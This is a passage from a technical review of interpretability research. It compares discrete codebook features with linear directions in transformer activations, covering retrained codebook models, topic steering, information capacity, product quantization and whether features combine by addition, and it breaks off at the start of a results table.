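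Tamkin and colleagues examined the codes in the model with one active code on both attention and MLP blocks, which had the lowest state accuracy. The first MLP block, whose input depends only on the current digit, used 11 codes, which tracked individual digits. The three later MLP blocks had *state codes*, which fired on the second digit of a particular state, such as the 0 in 40, and *state-plus-digit codes*, which fired on a particular digit after a particular state. Only 686 of the 1,000 combinations of a state and a following digit are valid, because a state's ten successors often share a first digit. Other codes were harder to explain. Some fired on all states with the same first digit, such as 51, 52 and 53, although these states are unrelated, and some followed no visible pattern.

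To measure how well the codes matched the states, they used each state code as a detector and compared it with single neurons. For each state, they measured the code's recall, the share of the state's occurrences on which it fired. They then set a threshold on every neuron to give the same recall, and kept the neuron with the highest precision, the share of firings that were correct. The codes averaged 97.1% precision, and the best neurons averaged 70.5%.

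The 100 states alone would fit into 128 dimensions without superposition, but the 686 combinations of state and digit would not. Codes can still work here because only one is active in each codebook at a time. The layer never adds two codes from the same codebook together, so they can point in similar directions without the interference that arises in the pentagon when fire and dogs are present together. But the same restriction probably caused much of the drop in state accuracy. Tamkin and colleagues did not report the precision of codes in the models with 16 or 128 active codes, which generated far more valid sequences.

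### Swapping one state for another

In their code-swapping experiment, Tamkin and colleagues replaced the active codes with the codes for a different state and ran the rest of the network. For example, if the input had just reached state 40, they could insert the codes for state 18 and check whether the model predicted the successors of 18. They measured the average distance between the altered predictions and the normal predictions for the new state over 500 random transitions.

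Swapping the state codes in the MLP blocks moved the predictions almost entirely to the new state, and swapping state-plus-digit codes moved them even further. Swapping the codes in a single MLP block, or in all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect. The network therefore stores the state redundantly across several MLP blocks, and no single code determines it.

This is strong evidence that the MLP codes affect the predictions. It is weaker evidence that codes are the right unit, because when only one code is active, it is the block's whole output at that position. Copying the MLP blocks' whole outputs from one run to another might also shift the predictions in an ordinary network. With a codebook, the same stored vector works in every sequence that reaches the state, whereas an ordinary network would produce a slightly different vector each time.

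### Language models with codebooks

Tamkin and colleagues then retrained two language models. One had a single layer and 21 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and worked on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. The other, from the Pythia family, had 24 layers and 410 million parameters, and worked on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-103 dataset. The rows without codebooks give the results of further training on the same data:

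| Model | Codebooks on | *k* | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 1 layer | nothing | – | 1.57 | 59.27% |
| TinyStories, 1 layer | attention | 8 | 1.66 | 57.91% |
| TinyStories, 1 layer | MLP | 100 | 1.57 | 59.47% |
| WikiText-103, 24 layers | nothing | – | 2.41 | 50.52% |
| WikiText-103, 24 layers | attention | 8 | 2.74 | 46.68% |
| WikiText-103, 24 layers | attention | 64 | 2.55 | 48.44% |
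| WikiText-103, 24 layers | MLP | 100 | 3.03 | 42.47% |

Adding codebooks reduced the small model's performance slightly or not at all. In the large model, eight codes per attention head raised the loss from 2.41 to 2.74, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 28%. An ordinary Pythia model with 160 million parameters, retrained on the same articles, had a loss of 2.72. Codebooks therefore raised the loss about as much as removing three-fifths of the parameters. Codebooks on the MLP blocks led to an even higher loss, though dividing each MLP vector into 16 parts with separate codebooks reduced it to 2.57.

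Tamkin and colleagues summarized the result as a more than 100-fold reduction in the information in an activation vector, usually for a loss of less than 5% in next-token accuracy. The 100-fold figure compares eight codes, or 91 bits, with a whole vector of 1,024 numbers. But each layer of the large model has 16 attention heads, and each head selects its own eight codes. Together the heads can pass on 1,456 bits, so the reduction for the layer is only about 11-fold. None of the language models in the table had codebooks on both the attention heads and the MLP blocks, so each could still pass continuous vectors through some components. Tamkin and colleagues also trained a one-layer TinyStories model with codebooks on both, which the table does not include.

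Surprisingly, a 24-layer model still writes largely grammatical English when every attention head has to choose eight vectors from a list. Tamkin and colleagues concluded that the computation inside such networks "is or can be made sparse" along understandable features. Their experiments support only "can be made", because they all used retrained networks, with a measurable loss of performance.

### What the codes respond to

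Many codes had a recognizable theme. In the large model, different codes fired on months after a preposition, evaluative words such as "excellent", names beginning with B, years in the 2000s, and units of area. The small model had codes for fighting, negative emotions, discoveries, and dialogue that begins with "You". Codes did not always fire on the obvious word. One code for fighting fired on "the" but not on the adjacent word "quarrel", perhaps because the network stores information at nearby tokens and retrieves it through attention. Researchers therefore have to judge a code by the text surrounding the tokens it fires on, which leaves more room to read a theme into it.

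Tamkin and colleagues also compared codes with neurons in the large model. They picked out codes with simple patterns, such as years beginning with 2, and wrote a regular expression (a text-search pattern) for each. Measured against these expressions, the codes were on average more than 30 percentage points more precise than the best neuron at the same recall. But the researchers had judged these codes readable before writing the patterns, which they acknowledge may favour the codes. They searched every neuron for the best match, which reduces the bias. A neutral test would start with the patterns and then search both the codes and the neurons for the best detectors.

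Even a neutral test of this kind would not show that codes are better than directions. The linear account also predicts that single neurons will be poor detectors, because it holds that features are spread across neurons. Codes would have to be compared with linear probes or with directions from a sparse autoencoder, and the paper does neither, though the first sparse autoencoders for language models appeared at about the same time. The neurons may also have been at a disadvantage in the finite-state experiment. Tamkin and colleagues count 128 neurons in each MLP layer, which is also the length of the layer's output vector. If they used coordinates of that output, rather than the values just after the nonlinear function, there was little reason to expect any one of them to match a state.

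Tamkin and colleagues give no figure for the share of codes that a person can interpret. In the one-layer models, most codes had a comprehensible meaning, but in the larger model many "appear uninterpretable at a glance". Their examples show that some codes are interpretable, but not how much of the network's behavior depends on them.

### Steering by topic

To test whether codes influence generated text, Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that fired on more than half the tokens in a passage and kept those that seemed to follow a topic. They then activated these codes at every token while the model wrote. They used the models with eight active codes per attention head, and tried two interventions. The lighter one replaced the active codes least similar to the activation vector, one for each topic code in that head's codebook. The heavier one replaced all eight with copies of a single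 topic code. These are the percentages of generated texts that mentioned the topic:

| Model | Topic | No steering | Lighter | Heavier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | Video game | 2.5 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
| WikiText-103 | Football | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| WikiText-103 | Movie | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90.0 |
| WikiText-103 | Song | 20.0 | 32.5 | 85.0 |
| TinyStories | Dragon | 2.5 | 65.0 | – |
| TinyStories | Slide | 2.5 | 95.0 | – |
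| TinyStories | Friend | 42.5 | 75.0 | – |
| TinyStories | Flower | 0.0 | 90.0 | – |
| TinyStories | Fire | 2.5 | 100.0 | – |
| TinyStories | Baby | 0.0 | 90.0 | – |
| TinyStories | Princess | 40.0 | 87.5 | – |

The topics often entered the text quite naturally. When steered towards football, the large model continued an opening about a war with text about an American football league in 1946. When steered towards songs, it continued an opening about a team that had won something by writing that the team had won a Grammy for gospel music. Tamkin and colleagues later also steered the gender of pronouns.

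The scoring was lenient, however. A text counted as mentioning a topic if it contained any of a few words. "Game" was enough for video games, though it would also match a football game, and a story about a boy who felt like "a real fireman" counted as a story about fire. Every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests about 40 texts per condition. The lenient scoring and small samples matter little for a rise from 2.5% to 95%, but more for the rise from 20% to 32.5% for songs. The scores also don't measure quality, and Tamkin and colleagues note that the steered children's stories were often incoherent.

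The heavier intervention also departs from the idea that a code is either on or off. Adding eight copies of a topic code gives a vector eight times as long as the code, which the codebook could never produce because it always chooses eight different codes. This is similar to steering with a direction and increasing its strength. The intervention also removes all the competing codes, so the experiment can't show whether the extra length or the lack of competition made it more effective.

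### Do codes match features one to one?

Features-as-points is most useful if features and codes match one to one. Tamkin and colleagues raise two worries about this match and a third about features that come in degrees.

A network might represent one feature with a combination of codes. For example, codes 1 and 2 together could stand for happiness and codes 1 and 3 for cars, so code 1 would mean nothing by itself. Tamkin and colleagues reply that choosing codes by cosine similarity is too simple to allow elaborate combinations, and that sparse autoencoders face the same problem.

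The argument from simplicity is weak. Suppose that codes 1 and 2 are perpendicular and equally long. An activation vector equal to their sum has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so the layer will select both unless other codes are closer. The layers before the codebook only have to learn to produce that vector. Such combinations are impossible within a codebook that allows only one active code, and the model whose codes matched states so well had this restriction. The language models that Tamkin and colleagues steered allow eight active codes per codebook.

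Combinations can also form across codebooks. Wu, Dossou and Liu (2024), in *CodeUnlearn*, argue that giving each attention head its own codebook can bring back superposition, because the heads' choices together represent far more than any single codebook can, and each codebook's contribution becomes hard to trace. The finite-state experiment is consistent with this, since changing the state required changing codes in several MLP blocks. In the steering experiment, a single topic also had several codes within the same codebook. The large model had 18 codes for video games in only four attention heads. Some of these may stand for narrower subjects, such as consoles or game reviews, but such a model has no single code for video games.

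Conversely, one code might stand for several features, and Tamkin and colleagues accept that this happens in their models. They suggest using larger codebooks or letting the number of active codes vary with the input, but say it is unclear whether either would solve the problem. They add that a single direction can also stand for several features.

Tamkin and colleagues' results for the finite-state machine suggest that larger codebooks would not help there. In the last MLP block, only 247 of the 10,000 codes were active on the test data, far fewer than the 686 combinations of state and digit. Different states shared codes even though thousands of codes were unused. Tamkin and colleagues found that the share of *pure* codes, which fire for only one state or one combination, was very high in an early layer and fell in later ones. States that shared a code also tended to have similar predictions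 for the next digit. They attribute this to later layers shifting from identifying the current state to predicting what comes next, which makes it unnecessary to separate states that lead to similar predictions.

On this explanation, a shared code in a late layer could still represent one feature, but that feature would be a particular set of likely next digits rather than a state. This is reasonable, and the similar predictions are independent evidence for it. But it lets proponents of the codebook account redefine features in the same way that critics object to in the linear account. Researchers can check a new definition against the known transitions of the finite-state machine, but if a code in a language model fires on both football and weather reports, they would need some other evidence that the two belong together.

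Tamkin and colleagues share the worry that codes cannot express degrees of a property such as sentiment, but they suggest that a network could use several codes, or different codes for different levels.

One claimed advantage of codebooks over the sparse autoencoders of 2023 is that a code the layer does not choose contributes exactly zero. Those autoencoders could leave many features slightly active and so pass information through small values. The TopK autoencoders described earlier also set all but $k$ entries to zero, although the remaining entries can still carry information in their exact values. In a network with codebooks only on its attention heads, the MLP blocks can pass much more of this information than any small coefficient could.

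### How far the method has scaled

The 410-million-parameter model from 2023 is still the main evidence on how retrained codebook networks scale. It is about a seventeenth the size of LLaMA 2 7B, one of the models in which researchers have found linear directions. In the paper, with eight codes per attention head, next-token accuracy fell by 1.4 points in the one-layer model and 3.8 points in the 24-layer model, and more of the larger model's codes were hard to interpret. These results are not encouraging, but the text differed between the two models, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

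Another obstacle is that codebooks slow a model down, because they have to compare each activation vector with thousands of codes at every attention head and every token. With a fast search library, codebooks reduced the number of tokens generated per second by 35% in a 70-million-parameter model and by 51% in the 410-million-parameter one. Without the library, the reductions were 51% and 69%.

In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) give slow generation and changes to the standard architecture as two of their reasons for preferring a different method to codebooks. Their method lets only a few neurons and attention units stay active during training and removes this restriction afterwards, so the finished model runs like any other. They tested it only on a very small TinyStories model, and its activations remain continuous, so the work does not test discrete codes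 at a larger scale. They also describe the evidence for codebooks as primarily qualitative. That is a little harsh, given the precision scores and steering experiments, but it is fair for the evidence that codes in language models are readable.

Wu and colleagues also retrained the model, but changed the layout in order to delete a topic from its knowledge. They used one codebook and placed it after the attention output joins the residual stream, so that information could not bypass it. The codebook sat between the encoder and decoder of a sparse autoencoder. To find the codes for a topic, they compared texts about it with copies in which unrelated words replaced the topic words, and deleted the codes that fired significantly more often on the originals. Performance dropped significantly when only one code could be active, so they allowed several, accepting that this might make the codes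 slightly less clear. This suggests that codebooks with one active code get good results partly because information can bypass them.

Other recent work uses codes to analyze a network's activation vectors without making the network compute with them. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) fits a codebook between two layers and uses the codes to reconstruct the higher layer from the lower one. *Internal Planning in Language Models* compresses hidden states into codes to study how far ahead a model plans. These methods don't require retraining the network, but they don't show whether a large model could work with codes alone.

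The nearest evidence at a larger scale comes from a different design. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a model that passes its final hidden state through a layer of human-interpretable concepts, which the company says imposes only a small, constant penalty as models grow. But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains that the design also includes a continuous remainder, which carries whatever the concepts fail to capture. A codebook that covered every route through a network would have no such remainder. When the developers removed it from their model, the score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36, where guessing gives 0.25. They kept the remainder, partly because they could not tell how the drop in performance would grow with scale.

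## Where the two descriptions coincide and where their predictions differ

Both descriptions represent an activation vector as a sum of vectors from a fixed list, but they differ in which numbers may multiply those vectors. Their shared form makes it easy to combine discrete and continuous parts, as in Guide Labs' concepts and remainder.

### Codes as directions with a fixed strength

Let the columns of the dictionary $A$ be the codes $c_1, \dots, c_C$. The output of a codebook layer is then

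$$\hat a = \sum_{i \in S} c_i = A s, \qquad s_i \in \{0, 1\}, \qquad s_1 + \dots + s_C = k.$$

This is the linear account's formula, $f(x) = A\,z(x)$, with zeros and ones in place of the strengths. The definition in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) requires only a weighted sum of vectors, so a sum in which every weight is 1 meets it. A network that computed with codes would therefore pass many tests for directions. A linear probe could usually detect the fire code, and adding the code to an activation vector would insert it.

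The reverse does not hold, because the linear account also allows 0.2 times the fire vector. In that account, the length of the vector is a convention, since doubling $a_i$ and halving $z_i$ gives the same activation vector. A code has no coefficient to offset a change in its length, so doubling its length changes its contribution.

From the other side, a TopK sparse autoencoder with $k = 1$ picks one entry from its dictionary, as a quantizer does, and also records a strength. Signal-processing engineers call this gain-shape quantization. For larger $k$, *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes a TopK autoencoder as selecting *K* vectors and using their weighted sum to reconstruct the input. Without the word "weighted", this would also describe a codebook layer. The methods therefore form a scale:

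| Method | What it records | Output when entries *i* and *j* are active |
|---|---|---|
| Single code | which entry | only one can be active |
| Sum of codes | which *k* entries | $c_i + c_j$ |
| Binary sparse autoencoder | which entries, up to *k* | $a_i + a_j + b$ |
| Ordinary TopK autoencoder | which entries, up to *k*, and the strength of each | $z_i a_i + z_j a_j + b$ |

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) introduced the binary autoencoder in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*. This autoencoder applies TopK and then replaces every positive number with 1 and every other number with 0. Quirke et al. point out that codebooks differ in being part of the network itself, choosing entries by cosine similarity rather than by dot product, using the same vectors for choosing and for output, and having no offsets. In a binary autoencoder, the offsets give each entry its own threshold.

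Quirke and colleagues also built a variant that divides the dictionary into $k$ groups and keeps the largest entry in each. This amounts to $k$ separate codebooks, each with at most one active code, which is known in signal processing as composite quantization.

Some descriptions fall between the last two rows. Quirke and colleagues cite work by Ayonrinde and colleagues that rounds each strength to 8 bits, or 256 levels. Codes and directions are thus the two ends of a range, and the disagreement is about how many levels of strength a network uses.

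### What the methods keep within a region

A quantizer divides activation space into regions and gives every vector in a region the same output. The standard way to fit one is *k-means* clustering, which sorts data into clusters and replaces each point with the average of its cluster. In *SplInterp*, Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) show that sparse autoencoders generalise this procedure. A TopK autoencoder with $M$ entries also divides the space, into up to $\binom{M}{k}$ regions, one for each set of $k$ entries. Within a region, its output is a linear function of the input plus a constant, so it still changes with the input. If all the codes have the same length, a codebook and a TopK autoencoder can have identical regions and differ only in their outputs within those regions.

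In both codebooks and TopK autoencoders, when two entries tie for the last place in the top $k$, a tiny change in the input can swap one for the other and abruptly change the reconstruction. Budd and colleagues note that ordinary ReLU autoencoders, which have no TopK step, do not have these jumps. A sudden change in a TopK autoencoder's reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the network under study is discrete.

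One study compared TopK autoencoders, k-means, and a method that fits a separate straight line through each cluster, using 100 points in a plane drawn from three clusters. The autoencoders reconstructed the points with less error than k-means but more than the separate lines. The separate lines are more accurate because they don't have to share directions across clusters, but this also means that a coordinate in one cluster is unrelated to the same coordinate in another. Autoencoders and sums of codes reuse their vectors across regions, so a researcher can label a vector "fire" once and apply the label everywhere.

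The extra information in an autoencoder can be useful. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), an early work on the TopK rule, cites a finding that classifiers do better when each point is assigned to several clusters to varying degrees than when it is assigned only to the nearest. But people built those classifiers on top of the clusters, and a network's own later layers may not use the degrees of membership.

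### An example in two dimensions

Take a codebook with two codes, (1, 0) for fire and (0, 1) for music, and the activation vectors (0.9, 0.3), (1.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.5). Their cosines with the fire code are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.77, and their cosines with the music code are 0.32, 0.32 and 0.64. Fire wins each time, so a codebook with $k = 1$ returns (1, 0) for all three. The autoencoders in this table use the same two vectors as directions, and the binary one switches an entry on if its coordinate exceeds 0.4:

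| Method | (0.9, 0.3) | (1.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Two codes | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Binary autoencoder, *k* = 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Ordinary autoencoder, *k* = 1 | (0.9, 0) | (1.8, 0) | (0.6, 0) |
| Ordinary autoencoder, *k* = 2 | (0.9, 0.3) | (1.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.5) |

The vector (1.8, 0.6) is twice (0.9, 0.3), but the single code does not record this difference in strength. A larger codebook would not help, because the two vectors have the same cosine with every possible code. A quantizer that chose the nearest code by distance could separate them, for example with codes at (1, 0) and (2, 0). Tamkin and colleagues also normalize the input to each codebook, which removes its scale before the comparison.

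This loss can matter because each codebook acts on the output of a single component. Doubling that output changes its share of the residual stream and therefore the direction of the total, and later rescaling does not undo this change in direction.

The vector (0.6, 0.5) contains nearly as much music as fire, but the single code (1, 0) records neither the music nor how close the choice was. The ordinary autoencoder with one active entry loses the music too. A larger codebook would help, since a third code at (0.7, 0.7) would be the closest match and could represent fire and music together.

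This codebook contains only one possible pair of codes, so when two codes are active, the layer returns (1, 1) for every input. The binary autoencoder's thresholds separate the first vector from the second but not the second from the third. The autoencoder with two active entries reconstructs all three vectors exactly, but it could also do so with many other pairs of directions.

Codes can also approximate graded strengths. Suppose a binary autoencoder has ten entries that each add (0.1, 0), with thresholds along the fire direction at 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95. It records any strength of fire between 0 and 1 to the nearest tenth, although each entry is only on or off. With enough entries and a large enough $k$, codes can approximate any set of graded directions. The codebook account therefore makes distinctive predictions only if something limits how much information the codes can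 carry.

### How much a codebook can carry

A codebook with $C$ codes, of which $k$ are active at once, has a capacity of $\log_2 \binom{C}{k}$ bits, which grows quickly with $k$. With 10,000 codes, the capacity is 13.3 bits for one active code and 25.6 bits for two.

The finite-state model with 128 active codes out of 20,000 has a capacity of about 1,112 bits. If the order mattered and codes could repeat, the capacity would be 128 × 14.29 = 1,829 bits. Ignoring the order removes $\log_2 128!$, or 716 bits, and ruling out repeats removes about another half a bit.

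Tamkin and colleagues describe their codebooks as tight bottlenecks that transmit much less information than activations stored at four bits per number. The appendix that supports this claim compares codebooks with a vector of 1,024 numbers, which takes 4,096 bits. That is the right comparison for the MLP blocks of their large language model, but not for their smaller networks or for attention heads, whose outputs are much shorter. The next table compares each codebook with the vector that it replaces, assuming that the heads share the layer's width equally, as is standard:

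| Codebook | Numbers in the vector | Codes | *k* | Capacity in bits | Bits for the vector at 4 per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-state model, MLP | 128 | 10,000 | 1 | 13 | 512 |
| Finite-state model, MLP | 128 | 20,000 | 16 | 184 | 512 |
| Finite-state model, MLP | 128 | 20,000 | 128 | 1,112 | 512 |
| Finite-state model, attention head | 32 | 20,000 | 128 | 1,112 | 128 |
| 24-layer model, attention head | 64 | 10,000 | 8 | 91 | 256 |
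| 24-layer model, attention head | 64 | 10,000 | 64 | 554 | 256 |
| 24-layer model, MLP | 1,024 | 10,000 | 100 | 803 | 4,096 |

With 128 active codes, a codebook on one of the finite-state model's attention heads could carry more than twice the information in the head's whole output at 16 bits per number. That model's good performance is therefore weak evidence that a network can work with discrete states. The same caution applies to the large model with 64 codes per head and to the version that divided each MLP vector into 16 parts with 64 active codes each. With the default 10,000 codes per codebook, the 16 parts together could carry about 8,900 bits, more than twice the 4,096 bits in the whole vector.

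These capacities are upper limits, and a layer reaches them only if it uses every possible set of codes equally often. Real codebooks fall well short of these limits. In one of the TinyStories models, a few codes fired very often and most fired rarely. In the finite-state model with one active code, the last MLP block used only 247 codes, which can carry less than 8 bits. A loose codebook might transmit little in practice, but its design does not guarantee this.

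Below, a codebook is *strict* if its capacity is far below that of the vector it replaces, and *loose* if the two are comparable. The value of $k$ alone does not determine whether a codebook is strict or loose, and comparisons with sparse autoencoders should also count bits. An autoencoder that chooses 8 entries out of 10,000 and stores each strength at 8 bits needs 91 bits for the choice and 64 for the strengths, or 155 in total, so it carries more information than a codebook with the same $k$.

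### Storing two numbers in one by rounding

A representation can also be partly discrete and partly continuous. In an appendix to their work on superposition, Elhage and colleagues show how to compress two numbers $x$ and $y$, each at least 0 and less than 1, into a single number:

$$t = \frac{\lfloor Zx \rfloor + y}{Z}.$$

Here $Z$ is a whole number, and the brackets mean rounding down. With $Z = 10$, $x = 0.37$ and $y = 0.52$, the product $Zx$ is 3.7, which rounds down to 3, so $t$ is 0.352. Multiplying $t$ by 10 gives 3.52. The whole part, 3, gives $x$ to within a tenth, and the fractional part, 0.52, is exactly $y$. So $t$ stores $x$ as one of ten levels and $y$ as a continuous value.

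Anyone who treated $t$ as an ordinary direction would misread it. Raising $t$ from 0.352 to 0.392 increases $y$ to 0.92 and leaves the level of $x$ unchanged. Raising it further to 0.412 moves $x$ up a level and drops $y$ to 0.12.

The scheme stores $x$ and $y$ more accurately than a linear scheme can in the same space. A linear scheme could keep $x$ and always use 0.5 for $y$, or it could store the average of the two. Either way, the squared errors for $x$ and $y$ add up to 1/12 on average, or about 0.083. Perfect rounding with $Z = 3$ reduces this to 1/108, or about 0.009, if the decoder uses the middle of each level for $x$. A network cannot compute sudden jumps exactly, but it can replace each jump with a steep slope. Elhage and colleagues found that, with $Z = 3$ and slopes 0.1 wide, the scheme still had a lower error than the linear ones.

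They nevertheless expected networks not to use it. Most of a network's computation is linear, so the network would have to unpack $t$ before using either number. This would be worthwhile only if the numbers had to pass through many layers unused. The steep slopes might also be hard to learn by gradient descent, since they have to line up exactly between compression and decompression. The scheme also needs many neurons, by their estimate 12 per level, or 36 before it starts to beat linear compression.

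The estimate assumes a single dimension and features that are always active, both of which are unfavorable to superposition. Elhage and colleagues suspected that superposition would do even better in large models, where features are sparse and there are many dimensions, but they called this an intuition. They left open whether networks can use non-linear representations effectively, and suggested looking for them in multi-layer autoencoders with a very narrow middle layer.

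Their objections apply only partly to codes. A later layer can detect a code with a single dot product, without unpacking anything. On–off features also need fewer neurons than rounding to many levels, since two ReLU neurons can make one steep step. The objection about learning still applies, because an ordinary network would need steep slopes to turn gradual inputs into codes, whereas a codebook layer has the choice of codes built in.

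### Four points of disagreement

Both accounts can describe an ordinary network without retraining it. If the codebook account is right, replacing an activation vector with its matching codes should barely change what later layers do.

**Combination.** Elhage and colleagues borrow an example from neuroscience with four shapes in four colors, or sixteen items. The linear account needs only eight vectors, one for each shape and color, and predicts that changing red to blue has the same effect on every shape:

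$$h(\text{blue triangle}) - h(\text{red triangle}) \approx h(\text{blue square}) - h(\text{red square}),$$

where $h$ is the activation vector for an item. A codebook with one active code needs sixteen codes. They could happen to satisfy this equation, but the account gives no reason to expect it. With two active codes, one for shape and one for color, the codebook makes the same prediction as the linear account. Evidence of addition therefore counts against single codes but not against sums of codes.

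A codebook with one code for each whole item would distinguish a scene containing a red triangle and a blue square from one containing a blue triangle and a red square, because each scene would activate a different pair of codes. The sum of the vectors for red, triangle, blue and square would be the same for both scenes. Elhage and colleagues mention this difficulty, known as the binding problem, but do not address it.

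If a strict codebook describes the network, replacing each feature's strength with a typical value should do little harm to performance. In the linear account, the replacement should remove information that later layers may need. But graded strengths do not guarantee a graded response. Tamkin and colleagues give the example of a network that applies a softmax, which converts numbers into proportions, to $(x,\ 2x - 1,\ 5x - 7)$. The first output is largest when $x$ is below 1, the second when $x$ is between 1 and 2, and the third when $x$ is above 2. A later layer can therefore distinguish low, medium and high values along a single direction. At $x = 1.5$, the output for "medium" is only 55% of the total. If all three numbers were ten times larger, it would be 99%, and the response would be almost discrete even though the feature had not changed.

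**Interpolation.** Researchers can move gradually from one activation vector $h_A$ to another, $h_B$, by setting

$$h_t = (1 - t)\,h_A + t\,h_B$$

and increasing $t$ from 0 to 1. With the codes for fire and music and $k = 1$, a path from (0.9, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.9) gives the fire code until $t = 0.5$ and the music code afterwards. If more codes are active, each switch matters less. The sum of $k$ roughly perpendicular codes of length 1 has a length of about $\sqrt{k}$, and swapping one code moves it by $\sqrt{2}$. The relative change is $\sqrt{2/k}$, which is 141% for one code, 50% for eight and 12.5% for 128. A loose codebook therefore produces a staircase that may be hard to distinguish from a slope.

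The linear account predicts no jumps in the activation vector, but it does not specify how later layers respond. Both accounts are therefore consistent with a network output that stays flat over some stretches and changes suddenly at others. A gradual response along the whole path would be evidence against a strict codebook.

The linear description needs two directions to represent two continuous quantities, such as latitude and longitude. A codebook that records each at 100 levels needs 10,000 codes if only one code is active at a time, or 200 if two are active. A direction also puts latitudes in order, while a codebook doesn't have to give neighboring latitudes similar codes.

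Some quantities need more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found features that are represented as circles in language models, and changed a model's output predictably by moving its hidden state along the circle. Either two directions or a ring of codes can describe a circle. The two descriptions differ in their predictions for points between the codes, which under a strict codebook would be equivalent to the nearest code.

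| | Strict codebook | Loose codebook | Linear account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | With one active code, a separate code for each combination; with a few, sums of whole codes | Sums of many codes, which can closely imitate added directions | Each feature adds the same direction whatever else is present |
| Strength | No effect unless the choice of codes changes | Several levels, each with its own set of codes | Strength varies continuously and can affect later layers |
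| Interpolation | Flat stretches separated by a few large jumps | Many small steps, close to a smooth change | Smooth change in the activation vector; the output may be smooth or abrupt |
| Continuous quantities | A limited number of values, with nothing in between | Fine gradations from overlapping sets of codes | Ordered positions along a direction, or along a curve that spans several directions, with meaningful values in between |

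## Whether features combine by addition

A language model can be given a text that combines familiar things in a way its training data never did, such as a story about a violin burning in a submarine. If features combine by addition, a layer can represent the story by summing directions it already has for the violin, the fire and the submarine. A codebook with one active code would have to use a code for something similar, which would lose part of the content.

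If only one code can be active at a time, the number of codes needed grows exponentially with the number of properties. Suppose inputs vary in 10 properties, such as color, shape and size, each with 10 possible values. A single codebook then needs 10<sup>10</sup> codes to tell all the possible inputs apart. If each property has its own codebook, 100 codes in total are enough. The linear account also needs at most 100 vectors, and fewer if some properties vary by degree, since ten sizes can share one direction.

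A single codebook with the same 100 codes, ten of them active at once, can also represent every input. But it also allows combinations with three colors and no shape. There are about 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> ways to choose ten codes from 100, and only about one in 1,700 of them includes exactly one value for each property.

Peng and colleagues use an everyday example to explain why a small dictionary tends to contain parts rather than combinations. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree", which is shorter than naming both. But to describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word, "nosidewalk", and would have saved nothing. The argument depends on trees and sidewalks sometimes appearing apart, because otherwise the compound word would give shorter descriptions.

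Some tasks do call for a code for each combination. Tamkin and colleagues found such codes for the states in their finite-state experiment. Twenty vectors could describe all 100 states by their first and second digits, but neither the 4 nor the 0 alone determines what follows state 40. A network has to represent the pair at some point, whether with a code or a direction.

### Product quantization

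*Product quantization*, a discrete method long used in data compression, builds combinations from parts. It cuts a vector into equal slices and replaces each slice with the nearest entry in that slice's own codebook. For example, it would cut (0.9, 0.1, −0.2, 0.8) into (0.9, 0.1) and (−0.2, 0.8) and replace each half separately. With ten entries in each codebook, 20 stored half-vectors can produce 100 different outputs. In general, $m$ slices with $C$ entries each can produce $C^m$ outputs from $mC$ stored pieces.

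This is also a form of addition. Joining two slices gives the same result as padding each with zeros and adding them:

$$(c_1, c_2, 0, 0) + (0, 0, c_3, c_4) = (c_1, c_2, c_3, c_4).$$

The padded vectors for different slices are always perpendicular, so they never interfere.

Tamkin and colleagues used this method, which they called *grouped codebooks*, to divide the MLP vectors of their 24-layer model into 16 slices. Next-token accuracy was 48.5%, about six points higher than with a single codebook per block and two points lower than without codebooks. Activating more codes in the single codebook had brought diminishing returns, which suggests that the grouping itself helped.

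But the grouped model also had 1,024 active codes per block, compared with 100 for the single codebook. Its codebooks trained at ten times the usual learning rate, which the researchers say raised the grouped model's accuracy by 4–5%. The higher rate could account for most of the six-point difference, and they do not report results for a single codebook trained at that rate.

The result also does not show that the slices correspond to properties. A slice is a run of 64 consecutive coordinates. If color and shape both affect the numbers in two slices, each slice's codebook may need a code for every combination of color and shape, which brings back the problem that grouping was meant to solve. Retraining could have moved different properties into different slices, but Tamkin and colleagues did not check whether it did. The grouped codebooks therefore show that a network can work with sums of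 discrete pieces, with some loss of accuracy, but not that those pieces are meaningful.

### From word analogies to unseen combinations

The best-known evidence for addition comes from word vectors. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between "man" and "woman". Adding the same gender vector to "king" should therefore give something near "queen". Researchers turned this into a test with questions of the form "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?". The answer is the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with

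$$\mathrm{emb}(b) - \mathrm{emb}(a) + \mathrm{emb}(c).$$

Lee and colleagues report that GloVe word vectors scored 75% on early analogy tests but less than 30% on BATS, a larger benchmark from 2016. A random guess from a large vocabulary would almost never be right, so even the lower score suggests that some relations between words can be represented by vector addition. The drop suggests that the early tests contained an unusually large share of these relations.

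In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested addition on combinations of concepts that they had left out of the fit. They took 2,458 requests, such as one for an adventure film at a particular cinema, each labeled with three or four of 47 concepts (location, theater name, genre and so on). The requests contained 90 different sets of concepts, and the researchers averaged the sentence vectors for each set. They then removed one set, used the other 89 to estimate a vector for each concept, and added the vectors for the removed set's concepts to predict its average.

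| Sentence vectors from | Cosine with true average | Same, shuffled labels | True average among 5 nearest | Same, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
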